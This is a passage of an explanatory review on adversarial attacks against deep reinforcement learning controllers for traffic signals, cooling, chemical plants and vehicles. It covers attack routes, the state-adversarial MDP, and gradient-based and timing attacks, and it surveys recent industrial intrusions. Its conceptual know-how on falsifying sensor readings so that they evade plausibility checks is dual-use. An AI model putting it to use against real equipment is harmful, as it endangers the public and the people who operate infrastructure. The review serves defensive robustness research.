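# Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning in cyber-physical and Internet of Things systems

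## What is a deep reinforcement learning controller, and where does one run physical equipment?

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to control a system. The network tries actions and receives a numerical score for the result, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have proposed, and in some cases installed, DRL controllers for traffic signals, vehicles, drones, power grids, cooling systems and wireless networks.

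Such equipment is part of a cyber-physical system (CPS), in which networked computers measure and control physical processes. Many of the measurements come from the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of networked devices, often cheap and unattended, that sense or act on the physical world. The controller gets information about its surroundings only through readings and messages, so someone who can falsify those can influence what the equipment does without touching the controller. Adversarial robustness is the controller's ability to keep working acceptably during such an attack.

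### One junction, every ten seconds

A deep reinforcement learning controller can run the traffic lights at a junction. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real crossing in Cologne, using the traffic simulator SUMO. Four roads meet there, each with two signal-controlled approach lanes. For each of the eight lanes, the controller receives the number of vehicles queueing and the time the first vehicle in the queue has waited. These sixteen numbers come from road sensors or from radio messages sent by the vehicles. The software divides queues by 40 vehicles and waits by 200 seconds to put them on a similar scale, then feeds them to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

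The network chooses one of eight phases. A phase is a set of green lights that never sends two streams of traffic into each other. The signal holds the chosen phase for ten seconds; if the phase is new, the first three of those seconds are yellow. The readings go into the network, its choice sets the lamps (the actuator), the lamps direct the traffic, and the traffic produces the next readings.

The *state* is the actual condition of the junction, including each vehicle's position and speed and the readings of the signal timers. The *observation* is what the controller receives, in this case the sixteen numbers, which leave out even the current phase. Falsifying the observation does not immediately change the state, but the state starts to change a few seconds later, when the lamps respond to traffic that isn't there. The network at this junction can choose only among eight conflict-free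 phases, so if misled it can cause long queues but cannot give green to crossing streams, whatever it has learned.

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state and action are all one needs to predict what comes next. Strictly, a controller with an incomplete observation faces a *partially observable* MDP, but Saleh and colleagues follow common practice and treat the observation as the input. The *policy*, usually written π, is the trained rule that turns an observation into an action, which here is the network.

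The reward at the junction is the improvement over the last ten seconds:

r = (fall in total head-of-queue waiting time) / 200 + (fall in total queue length) / 40

Suppose the total waiting time at the heads of the queues drops from 300 to 200 seconds, and the queues shrink from 30 vehicles to 26. The reward is 100/200 + 4/40 = 0.6. If the queues grow, the reward is negative.

A controller that chased only the next reward would do badly, since switching phase costs three seconds of yellow now and pays off later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

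Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the junction it is 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away, or about 17 minutes, still counts 37% as much as an immediate one. This matters for attacks because one bad phase can lower the controller's rewards for many decisions afterwards.

The last basic term is the *action value*, or Q. It is the return one should expect from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy from then on:

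Q(s, a) = the expected value of Gₜ, given state s and action a at time t

Some algorithms learn Q and derive the actions from it, while others adjust the policy directly, a division that *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) also uses. Several combine the two. Four names come up constantly:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q for every available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate.
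- PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, in deliberately small steps. The junction uses PPO.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as a valve opening: one network outputs the action and a second estimates its Q, which serves to correct the first.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs a policy with an estimate of Q, but gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring.

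The junction's controller trained for 100,000 steps. At one decision every ten seconds, that is about eleven and a half days of traffic, and its early choices were close to random. A city would probably not allow this at a busy junction, which is one reason most training happens in simulation.

### What an attacker may change

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the controller's input that somebody has chosen in order to do harm. If o is the honest observation and δ the change, the controller receives o + δ. With no limit on δ the exercise would be trivial, so researchers give the attacker a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon). The usual way to measure the change is the l-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single input:

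‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This caps each reading separately but not the total. With ε = 0.5 and a queue scale of 40, the attacker can add 20 false vehicles to the reading for one lane and another 20 to the reading for the lane beside it. Saleh and colleagues tried budgets of 4, 10 and 20 vehicles per lane.

However, a norm does not account for what is physically possible. It would let the attacker delete vehicles that are really there, or edit readings from a road on the far side of the junction. Saleh and colleagues therefore allowed their attacker only to add vehicles, and only on one approach. Restrictions like these make an attack *realizable*, meaning that it uses only changes a real attacker could make through a physical or network channel. Two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in how realizable they are, so the budget alone is a poor measure of danger.

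Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the policy's weights and can calculate which small change to the input will change the output most. A *black-box* attacker does not have the weights, but can, for instance, watch the controller and train an imitation of it. In the Cologne study, an imitation that saw only one approach and the signal phases predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that saw all sixteen numbers. Attacks using the weaker imitation still lengthened waits at the junction.

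### Where learned policies run real equipment

This matters in practice because some operators let learned policies run physical equipment, though far fewer than one would expect from the number of papers.

The clearest example of a deep network controlling physical equipment is cooling. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one to control air-cooling units in a working commercial data centre. They had no good simulator to train it in, because server loads shift, servers get moved, and heat in a large room is exceptionally hard to model accurately. So they used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from logs of past operation without experimenting on live equipment. Because the logs were also limited, they built some known physics into the structure of the network.

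Over about 2,000 hours of experiments, the controller saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. Cooling takes 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, so this is roughly 4 to 8% of the total. The project page of Zhan and colleagues describes experiments in two server rooms, with the network controlling four, six or all of the cooling units in each. In one room, the network and a conventional controller each ran four units for 14 days. The conventional controller was a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop, the standard industrial formula, which makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

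The comparison is good by the standards of the field, but not conclusive. In one two-day test, the PID loop ran in mid-May 2024 and the network at the end of June, so the season changed along with the controller. On a separate test rig with 22 servers, two rival learning methods cut energy use but did poorly on thermal safety, so not all reinforcement learning methods save energy safely. The 2,000 hours are evidence of how the controller handles shifting loads and ordinary operation, but not of how it would respond to a falsified temperature.

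A chemical plant in Japan has a longer record. At ENEOS Materials' site in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation tower about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a conference report sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes how the company automated the task. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from plant data, then reviewed its behaviour and trained it further when they could not explain an action or see the energy benefit. For the next six months the software only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. After that, the software controlled the valves directly.

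The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after almost a year of testing and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Control Global reports that the system has now run for more than four years. These figures come from the supplier and the customer, and the steam saving is relative to operators adjusting valves by hand, not to another algorithm. The safeguards around the policy are more relevant to robustness. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Fixed rules limited the policy's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) remained active, and operators could switch the policy off.

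The algorithm ENEOS uses, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is apparently not *deep* reinforcement learning. As its name suggests, it uses kernels. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) describes the parent method, which estimates how good a situation is by comparing it with stored samples. Bell-shaped similarity functions give near samples a lot of weight and distant ones almost none. The method has no layered network, and the thesis treats combining it with deep learning as a separate extension. A later relative of the algorithm, described in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), also relies on kernels. ENEOS therefore shows that a plant will let a learned policy control its valves, but not that it would let a deep network do so. A false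 level reading could presumably mislead either kind of controller, but attack results for one may not carry over to the other.

The technique is now moving from use on a single tower to a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that a new version of its CENTUM plant control system, on sale from November 19, 2026, includes AI functions as standard. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, the control function uses FKDPP and runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary control loops. The article also reports that more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been delivered since 1975, but that figure covers the whole product line, and the number of plants that will switch on the new function is unknown.

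*Reinforcement learning for building controls* (2020), a review in *Applied Energy*, found that only 11% of the applications it covered were in real buildings, although one might expect buildings to see the most real use because mistakes there usually cause only discomfort. It listed security and robustness among the barriers, along with the amount of training data needed and the difficulty of moving a controller from one building to another. *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management* (2021), a survey, likewise found that the vast majority of the studies it covered were in simulation only, and that most algorithm designs neglected safety.

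The 11% figure is old, and the true share today may well be higher. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, distinguish between roles for a learned policy that such counts do not separate. The policy may replace the conventional loop and drive the equipment itself, or work alongside an optimiser that plans ahead from a model of the building. It may also only tune an existing PID loop or choose its target temperature. A policy that can only pick a setpoint within a comfort band can do less damage when given false readings than one that drives the valve.

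### Why most of the evidence is simulated

Traffic signals illustrate the gap between simulation and deployment. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay in simulation than with fixed-time signals, and 34.4% less than with signals that respond to detected vehicles. Physical tests of attacks must be even rarer, since few owners would let researchers feed false readings to a live plant or a public junction. Most of the evidence about attacks on these controllers, including the Cologne study, therefore comes from simulators as well.

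In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-signal controllers in one simulated setting and ran them in another that differed in a known way: noisy or dead detectors, late commands, different driving, or a different goal. They used ten road networks modelled on five real places. Performance fell under every kind of mismatch, and most of all when the signals responded late. Of the 18 remedies they tested, some dealt well with late or restricted commands, but for the other mismatches a remedy that helped on one network could fail on another. Both settings were simulated, so the experiment cannot measure the full gap between simulation and an actual street.

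Nobody was attacking those controllers. When somebody is, a simulation could overstate or understate the damage. A simulated junction usually has no engineer who notices the queues and no fixed limits like those ENEOS kept, so an attack may look more damaging than it would be in practice. But it usually has no broken detectors or late commands either, and those problems might make a real controller easier to disrupt.

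## Why does attacking a physical controller differ from fooling an image classifier?

A physical controller's output affects its next input. If an attack causes a traffic signal to choose one bad phase, the queues are longer when it makes its next decision. Altering a few pixels may cause an image classifier to return the wrong label, but that label has no effect on the next picture.

This loop mostly helps attackers, while the physics of the equipment mostly hinders them. The size of each effect depends on where the attacker enters the system.

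### Ways in

Surveys usually sort attacks on DRL by the mathematical quantity the attacker changes. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) uses state, action, model and reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Sorting attacks by what the attacker must gain access to is more useful for judging a real threat.

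| Way in | What the attacker changes | Access this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A reading, at its source | Often just physical reach, for a roadside or building sensor; for a camera, an object in its view |
| Messages between devices | A reading or report on its way | A radio whose messages the receiver accepts, or a foothold on the internal network of a plant or vehicle |
| Actuator commands | The controller's output | Write access to the device that moves the valve, brake or lamp |
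| Reward signal | The score from which the network learns | Access to whatever produces the score, while the controller is still learning |
| Training pipeline | Logs, simulator, code or finished weights | An account at the organisation that trains the controller, or at one of its suppliers |
| Other agents | The surroundings themselves | A car on the same road, or a device with a legitimate place on the same network |

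Some attacks on physical controllers require no break-in. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on a camera-guided system that had learned to grasp objects. A printed sticker in the scene could stop it from doing its job, and the attacker needed no access to the camera or the software. Inside a car, by contrast, the attacker has to get onto the CAN (controller area network) bus, the shared wiring over which the components exchange data. The original CAN standard has no way to check who sent a message, so a single compromised component may be enough to forge both readings and commands.

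The reward affects the network only during learning, but it often comes from the same sensors as the observation, as at the Cologne junction. If that controller kept learning after deployment, false vehicle reports would corrupt both its observations and its reward. An attacker who tampers with the training pipeline can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers later.

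Several of these routes are easier when devices are cheap, unattended or old. A cheap sensor may lack the computing power to authenticate its messages, and anyone can reach one mounted on a lamp post. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, so some of it was built before anyone expected it to be on a wider network. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that operators are now connecting their industrial networks to ordinary office networks. This exposes many legacy devices with weak security, and an attacker can easily alter the data they send or receive.

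### How a constant error grows

A small calculation shows what the loop does to a false reading. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, for example a temperature that is x degrees too high. Left alone, x grows by a tenth at every step. The controller applies a correction u:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t)

With an honest sensor the correction is u = −k·x, where the gain k is the strength of the response to each unit of error. Now suppose an attacker adds a constant bias b to the sensor. The controller receives x + b, so

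u(t) = −k·(x(t) + b)

and substituting this into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)·x(t) − k·b

If k is between 0.1 and 2.1, the factor (1.1 − k) is between −1 and 1, and x settles at a fixed value x\*. At that point x(t+1) and x(t) are both equal to x\*:

x\* = (1.1 − k)·x\* − k·b

(k − 0.1)·x\* = −k·b

x\* = −k·b / (k − 0.1)

The system therefore ends up kb/(k − 0.1) away from its target. For three values of k, starting from x = 0, the sizes are:

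| Gain k | Change in the first command | Final offset | Steps to get halfway there | Final error on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6b | 1.2b | 1 | 0.2b |
| 0.2 | 0.2b | 2b | 7 | b |
| 0.11 | 0.11b | 11b | 69 | 10b |

The same bias is amplified 1.2 times, 2 times or 11 times, so the size of a perturbation does not measure its harm.

The second column shows that a test suited to classifiers can be misleading for controllers. A natural test for a classifier is to measure how much its output changes when its input changes a little. By that test, the controller with k = 0.11 looks the safest of the three because its first command barely moves, yet it ends up furthest from the target. A short simulation would also be misleading, because the offset at k = 0.11 doesn't exceed the one at k = 0.6 until the twelfth step.

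The last column shows the value an engineer would see, x\* + b. At k = 0.6 the display is off by only 0.2b, while the real error is six times as large. At k = 0.11 the display is off by 10b, so somebody would probably notice. The worst case here is also the easiest to spot, though this may not be true of other attacks.

The amplification also depends on the equipment. If x shrank by a tenth at each step instead of growing, the offset would be kb/(k + 0.1), which is always smaller than b. A neural network also does not have one fixed gain and may respond more strongly in some conditions than in others, so a bias that is harmless on one day could be serious on another.

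### Choosing the moment

Feedback also corrects errors. In the example, a single false reading pushes x away by kb, and the displacement then dies out. It halves with every step at k = 0.6, but takes 69 steps to halve at k = 0.11. An attacker who can interfere only briefly therefore has to pick a moment when the system has no time to recover. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until an attack makes it steer the wrong way in a curve.

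In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took simulated runs that had been safe, shifted the system's state slightly at one moment, and let the controller continue without further interference. The shift changed the system's actual state, as a bump or turbulence might, and not just a sensor reading. In a model of an F-16 fighter jet, random shifts led to a safety violation 0.01% of the time, compared with 2.6% when a search procedure chose shifts from the same range. For a simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC, the rate rose from 2.8% to 14.8%.

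These results suggest that the choice of disturbance matters a great deal, even among disturbances of the same size. But they are little help in judging how large a disturbance a robot can tolerate, because Xiong and colleagues widened the permitted range for the robots until every controller had some failures. For the F-16, they used a range that came with the model. Even with the search, most of the shifts did not cause a violation.

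The consequences of attacking a physical controller are also harder to undo than a wrong label on a photograph. A collision cannot be reversed, and some physical damage continues after the attack has stopped. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an attack had disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. Food that spoils during such an outage is still lost after the cooling system is restored.

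### What holds an attacker back

An attacker can change the real state only by physical means. Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody can attack a drone by creating an obstacle from nothing, suspending gravity or switching off the wind, and they argue that this greatly reduces an attacker's practical options.

False readings are less constrained, but they still have to be plausible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sulfuric acid tank, where a falsified level must not exceed the maximum that the sensor can measure. Other instruments add further constraints. If the reported level falls while the flow meters show more acid entering than leaving, the system can detect the inconsistency, provided it has been programmed to check for it. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to falsify the level and flow readings so that they agree, which may require breaking into several devices.

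Vehicles have a similar protection because they often combine several kinds of sensor, but it is patchy because some sensors reach farther than others. Demontis and colleagues give a range of up to 200 metres for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a similar range for radar, and only about 100 metres for cameras. On those figures, radar but not cameras could help show that a lidar reading of an obstacle 150 metres ahead was false.

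Attackers may also lack information, or get it too late. Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker may learn what a system is doing only after a few seconds, when its state has already changed. That delay might matter little at a junction where the controller makes one decision every ten seconds, but more on a motorway, where a car travels about 30 metres a second.

Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their review because they considered them less feasible against real cyber-physical systems. Demontis and colleagues agree that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge of the system, but they value white-box attacks as a worst case. Both positions seem reasonable, since a worst case helps an engineer set safety limits but is a poor forecast of what an intruder will manage.

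All this gives more content to the idea of a *realizable* attack. Besides keeping its change δ within the perturbation budget, such an attack has to meet conditions like these:

- δᵢ = 0 for every input i that the attacker cannot reach. An attacker confined to one approach of the Cologne junction could alter at most four of its sixteen inputs.
- The false observation o + δ is one that the equipment could plausibly have produced, given its earlier readings and its other sensors.
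- The attacker can work out δ in time, from information that is actually available.

Realizable attacks can be larger than the ones researchers usually study, so they are not just a weaker subset of them. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually keep the change small so that a person won't notice it, and Ilahi and colleagues likewise describe attacks on DRL as "imperceptible" perturbations. But usually nobody is checking the queue count for each lane every ten seconds. Adding twenty false vehicles is a big change, yet it may still go undetected if the road has room for them. A controller that withstands every tiny perturbation of all its inputs could therefore still fail when one input is very wrong but still plausible.

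### The threat in late 2026

Attackers already reach the kind of equipment that would supply a learned controller's readings. Much of it is programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors.

In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into PLCs at US water facilities. The devices were exposed to the internet and had default passwords, according to the US government advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). At that stage the group mostly defaced screens. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) follows its more recent campaign, and IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings. In that campaign, the intruders could change the logic that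 runs physical processes and the values on operators' screens. They also rewrote safety logic, which degraded alarms.

False values on a screen matter especially for learned controllers. Operators at the ENEOS plant could switch the policy off if it misbehaved, but only if their displays showed that something was wrong.

Other incidents in 2026 had wider effects. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) reports that an attack on July 26 and 27 disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 Minnesota communities. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* cites a four-day shutdown of a British power plant as an example of how easily low-effort attacks can hit small utilities. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in making the danger look large. But Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater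 Systems Sector To Protect OT* carries a similar warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was seeing a significant increase in the targeting of water-sector PLCs. Muncaster's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that a third of the industrial organisations surveyed by SANS, a training organisation, had had an incident, after the largest one-year jump SANS has recorded.

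*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts to get into poorly protected PLCs. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time required. The scripts look like legitimate monitoring tools and can read and write the controllers' memory. The agencies think the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They also warn that owners who leave remote access to outside contractors may not realise their equipment is exposed.

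FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a broader warning issued on December 5, states that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI. The FBI describes attackers who automate the steps of a network break-in, from finding weak points and trying passwords to stealing data. It does not describe anyone manipulating physical equipment. The warning is therefore good evidence that break-ins are becoming faster, but not that attackers have started to mislead controllers.

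None of these warnings and incident reports describes a field attack on a DRL controller. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since few of these controllers are in service and an investigator might record a strange valve movement without tracing it to a misled policy. A simpler explanation is that an intruder who can rewrite a PLC's logic has little reason to calculate a false reading that would mislead the policy. Misleading the policy becomes attractive when the attacker can reach only a sensor or a message, or when fixed limits and alarms would stop an obviously dangerous command.

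## How is a worst-case attack on a policy defined and computed?

Physics and limited access rule out many attacks on a controller, but an engineer will want to know how bad the worst remaining attack is. Finding out requires defining exactly what the attacker may do, then searching through those options.

### The state-adversarial model

The standard statement comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They added an attacker to the Markov decision process and named the result the *state-adversarial MDP* (SA-MDP). Each time step has four parts:

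1. The system is in its true state s.
2. The attacker, who knows s, picks a false state ŝ from an allowed set B(s).
3. The policy receives ŝ and chooses action a with probability π(a|ŝ).
4. The action a and the true state s determine the reward and the next state.

The attacker can therefore do harm only by making the agent choose a bad action. Like the Cologne study, the model treats an unaltered observation as if it were the whole state.

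Most experiments let B(s) contain every point within ε of s in the l-infinity norm, but the theory works for any set. For the Cologne attacker, B(s) could contain only reports that add at most 20 vehicles per lane on one approach. Much of what makes an attack realizable can be included in the definition of B(s), but some conditions require more. The attacker must keep track of its past reports if false readings have to agree with earlier ones, and it must plan with partial information if it sees only one approach.

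The budget can also cover a whole run. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) limit the combined size of all the changes:

(‖δ₁‖ₚᵖ + ‖δ₂‖ₚᵖ + … + ‖δ_T‖ₚᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

With the usual budget, an attacker can spend ε again at every decision. With this one, a large change now leaves less for later.

The SA-MDP does not cover attacks that disturb the equipment itself. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these attacks as a separate family, in which a trained adversary applies forces or changes physical parameters during a run.

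### The best attack is itself a control problem

Suppose the policy is fixed. Let V(s) be the return from state s when the attacker makes the most harmful choice at every step. Then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The square bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state s′. The two sums average this over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. The minimum then selects the false state with the lowest average.

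This is the equation for an optimal controller with the maximum replaced by a minimum. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the false states, its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and the policy under attack is part of its environment. An optimal attack therefore exists under the same mild conditions as an optimal controller, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. Any algorithm that can train a controller can also train an attacker.

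For a small system, one can solve the equation exactly by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the formula to each state repeatedly until the values stop changing, which they always do. But sixteen readings with 40 possible values each already have about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, so attacks on real policies have to approximate the solution.

### There may be no best policy to defend with

An ordinary MDP has a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a toy system to show that the defender in a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) may have no such policy.

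The toy system has three states in a circle, and the controller can stay or move to the next one. Moving earns 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and every other choice earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may report any of the three states.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
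|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. The attacker reports state 2 when the system is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the others, so the policy always makes the wrong choice. A policy that tosses a coin is immune because it ignores the report.

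A best policy would have to match the highest figure under attack in every column. To earn 100 from state 2, it must stay regardless of which state is reported, because the attacker can report any state. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, whereas flipping a coin earns 50.

The result applies only to policies that react to the latest observation, and only when one policy must be best from every starting state. A designer who knows where the system usually starts can still look for the policy that does best on average. Memory can also help. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), tests this in a small grid with a goal and some traps, where an attacker can shift the reported position by one cell. Under this attack, the best ordinary policy repeatedly hit a trap, while a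 policy with a memory of eight internal states got close to a perfect score.

That grid contained no neural network, so the weakness does not come only from deep learning. A policy that is optimal when its readings are accurate can perform badly when they are falsified. However, the 2020 paper bounds the possible loss by how much the policy's actions vary within B(s), and designers can reduce that variation in training.

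### Flipping one decision

The simplest attacks ignore the future and try to spoil the current decision. Suppose a controller chooses between two actions, and the first is worth w·s more than the second, where s holds three scaled readings and

w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2)

If s = (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), the margin is 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.08, and the controller picks the first action. An attacker who adds δ changes the margin to 0.08 + w·δ. The most harmful δ within an l-infinity budget lowers each reading that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, all by the full ε:

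δ = −ε·sign(w) = (−ε, +ε, −ε)

w·δ = −ε·(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −ε

So the choice flips once

ε > margin / (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = 0.08 / 1.0 = 0.08

With ε = 0.1, the false readings are (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) and the margin becomes −0.02. If each reading instead moved independently by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the choice would flip only about once in 180 times. To flip the choice, an attacker who can alter only the first reading must change it by more than 0.16, and one who can alter only the third must change it by more than 0.4.

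The threshold may also explain why controllers that take camera images are so easy to disturb. The sum in the denominator has one term per input, so if the weights stayed about the same size, thousands of pixels would lower the threshold to a tiny change per pixel.

A neural network is not linear, but over a small region it is often close to it. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) uses this. It calculates the gradient, which is the list of slopes of some measure of harm J with respect to each input, and treats those slopes as the weights:

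δ = ε·sign(∇ₒ J(o, a\*)), with J(o, a\*) = −log π(a\*|o)

Here a\* is the action the policy prefers given the honest observation o. Raising J makes that action less likely.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM, a method from image classification, to controllers for four Atari video games. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the gradient of its choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities before calculating the gradient. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently reported that small FGSM perturbations easily fooled a controller for the game Pong.

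These early results show how sensitive the networks were, but an attacker could not have delivered such a change through an ordinary camera, because eight-bit images have steps of about 0.004 and a change of 0.001 is lost in rounding. Another variant in Huang and colleagues, more relevant to hacked sensors, limits the total change instead of the change per input, so the attacker can alter a few inputs a lot. In Pong this produced a fake ball below the real one, and for the same ε it did the most damage of the three variants tested.

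*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

oᵏ⁺¹ = Π( oᵏ + α·sign(∇ₒ J(oᵏ, a\*)) )

The projection Π moves any reading outside the budget back to the budget's boundary. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM because it can account for the network's nonlinearity, but it needs more computation for every decision.

Both methods need a measure of harm, and the choice matters more than one might expect. The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues (2020) looks for the false state that changes the policy's output the most. For a continuous action with equal weight on each component, that means

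maximise ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖² over ŝ in B(s)

At ŝ = s the slope of this distance is zero, so the search has to start with some random noise.

An older approach uses the *critic*, the network that estimates future reward during training, to look for the most damaging action, so it depends on how accurate the critic is. On a simulated humanoid with 376 readings, an ordinary PPO controller averaged a return of 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under the critic attack and 1,140 under MAD. The critic attack failed because PPO learns only how good a state is, not how good each action is (Q). The attack therefore looked for a false state that would be bad to be in, but a controller given that false state may still act sensibly. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also devised *Robust Sarsa*, in which the attacker learns its own estimate of Q by watching the fixed policy. This cut the return to 1,036.

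### Why ruining one decision may not ruin the return

A large change in a policy's action is not necessarily harmful. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's readings, it wandered a little but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same perturbation budget on the readings for the area in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Their attack, STAR, learns which readings are worth changing.

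An attacker who always causes the mistake with the largest immediate loss can do less total damage than one who plans ahead. Suppose a false reading can cause either of two mistakes. The first reduces the reward by 5, after which the system recovers. The second reduces it by only 1 but takes the system next to a hazard, where one more false reading will reduce it by 20. An attacker who looks only one step ahead chooses the first mistake and causes a total loss of 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attacker who plans ahead chooses the second and causes a total loss of 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8.

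A perfect critic would not help here, because Q is calculated as if the policy will receive correct readings from the next step on. With correct readings the robot drives away from the hazard, so the second mistake lowers Q by about 1. The worst-case equation includes V(s′), the return when the attack continues, which the one-step methods lack.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker may also want to interfere rarely, to avoid detection. The Cologne controller makes 360 decisions in an hour, so there are 2³⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁰⁸) possible patterns of attacking and waiting, which is too many to try them all.

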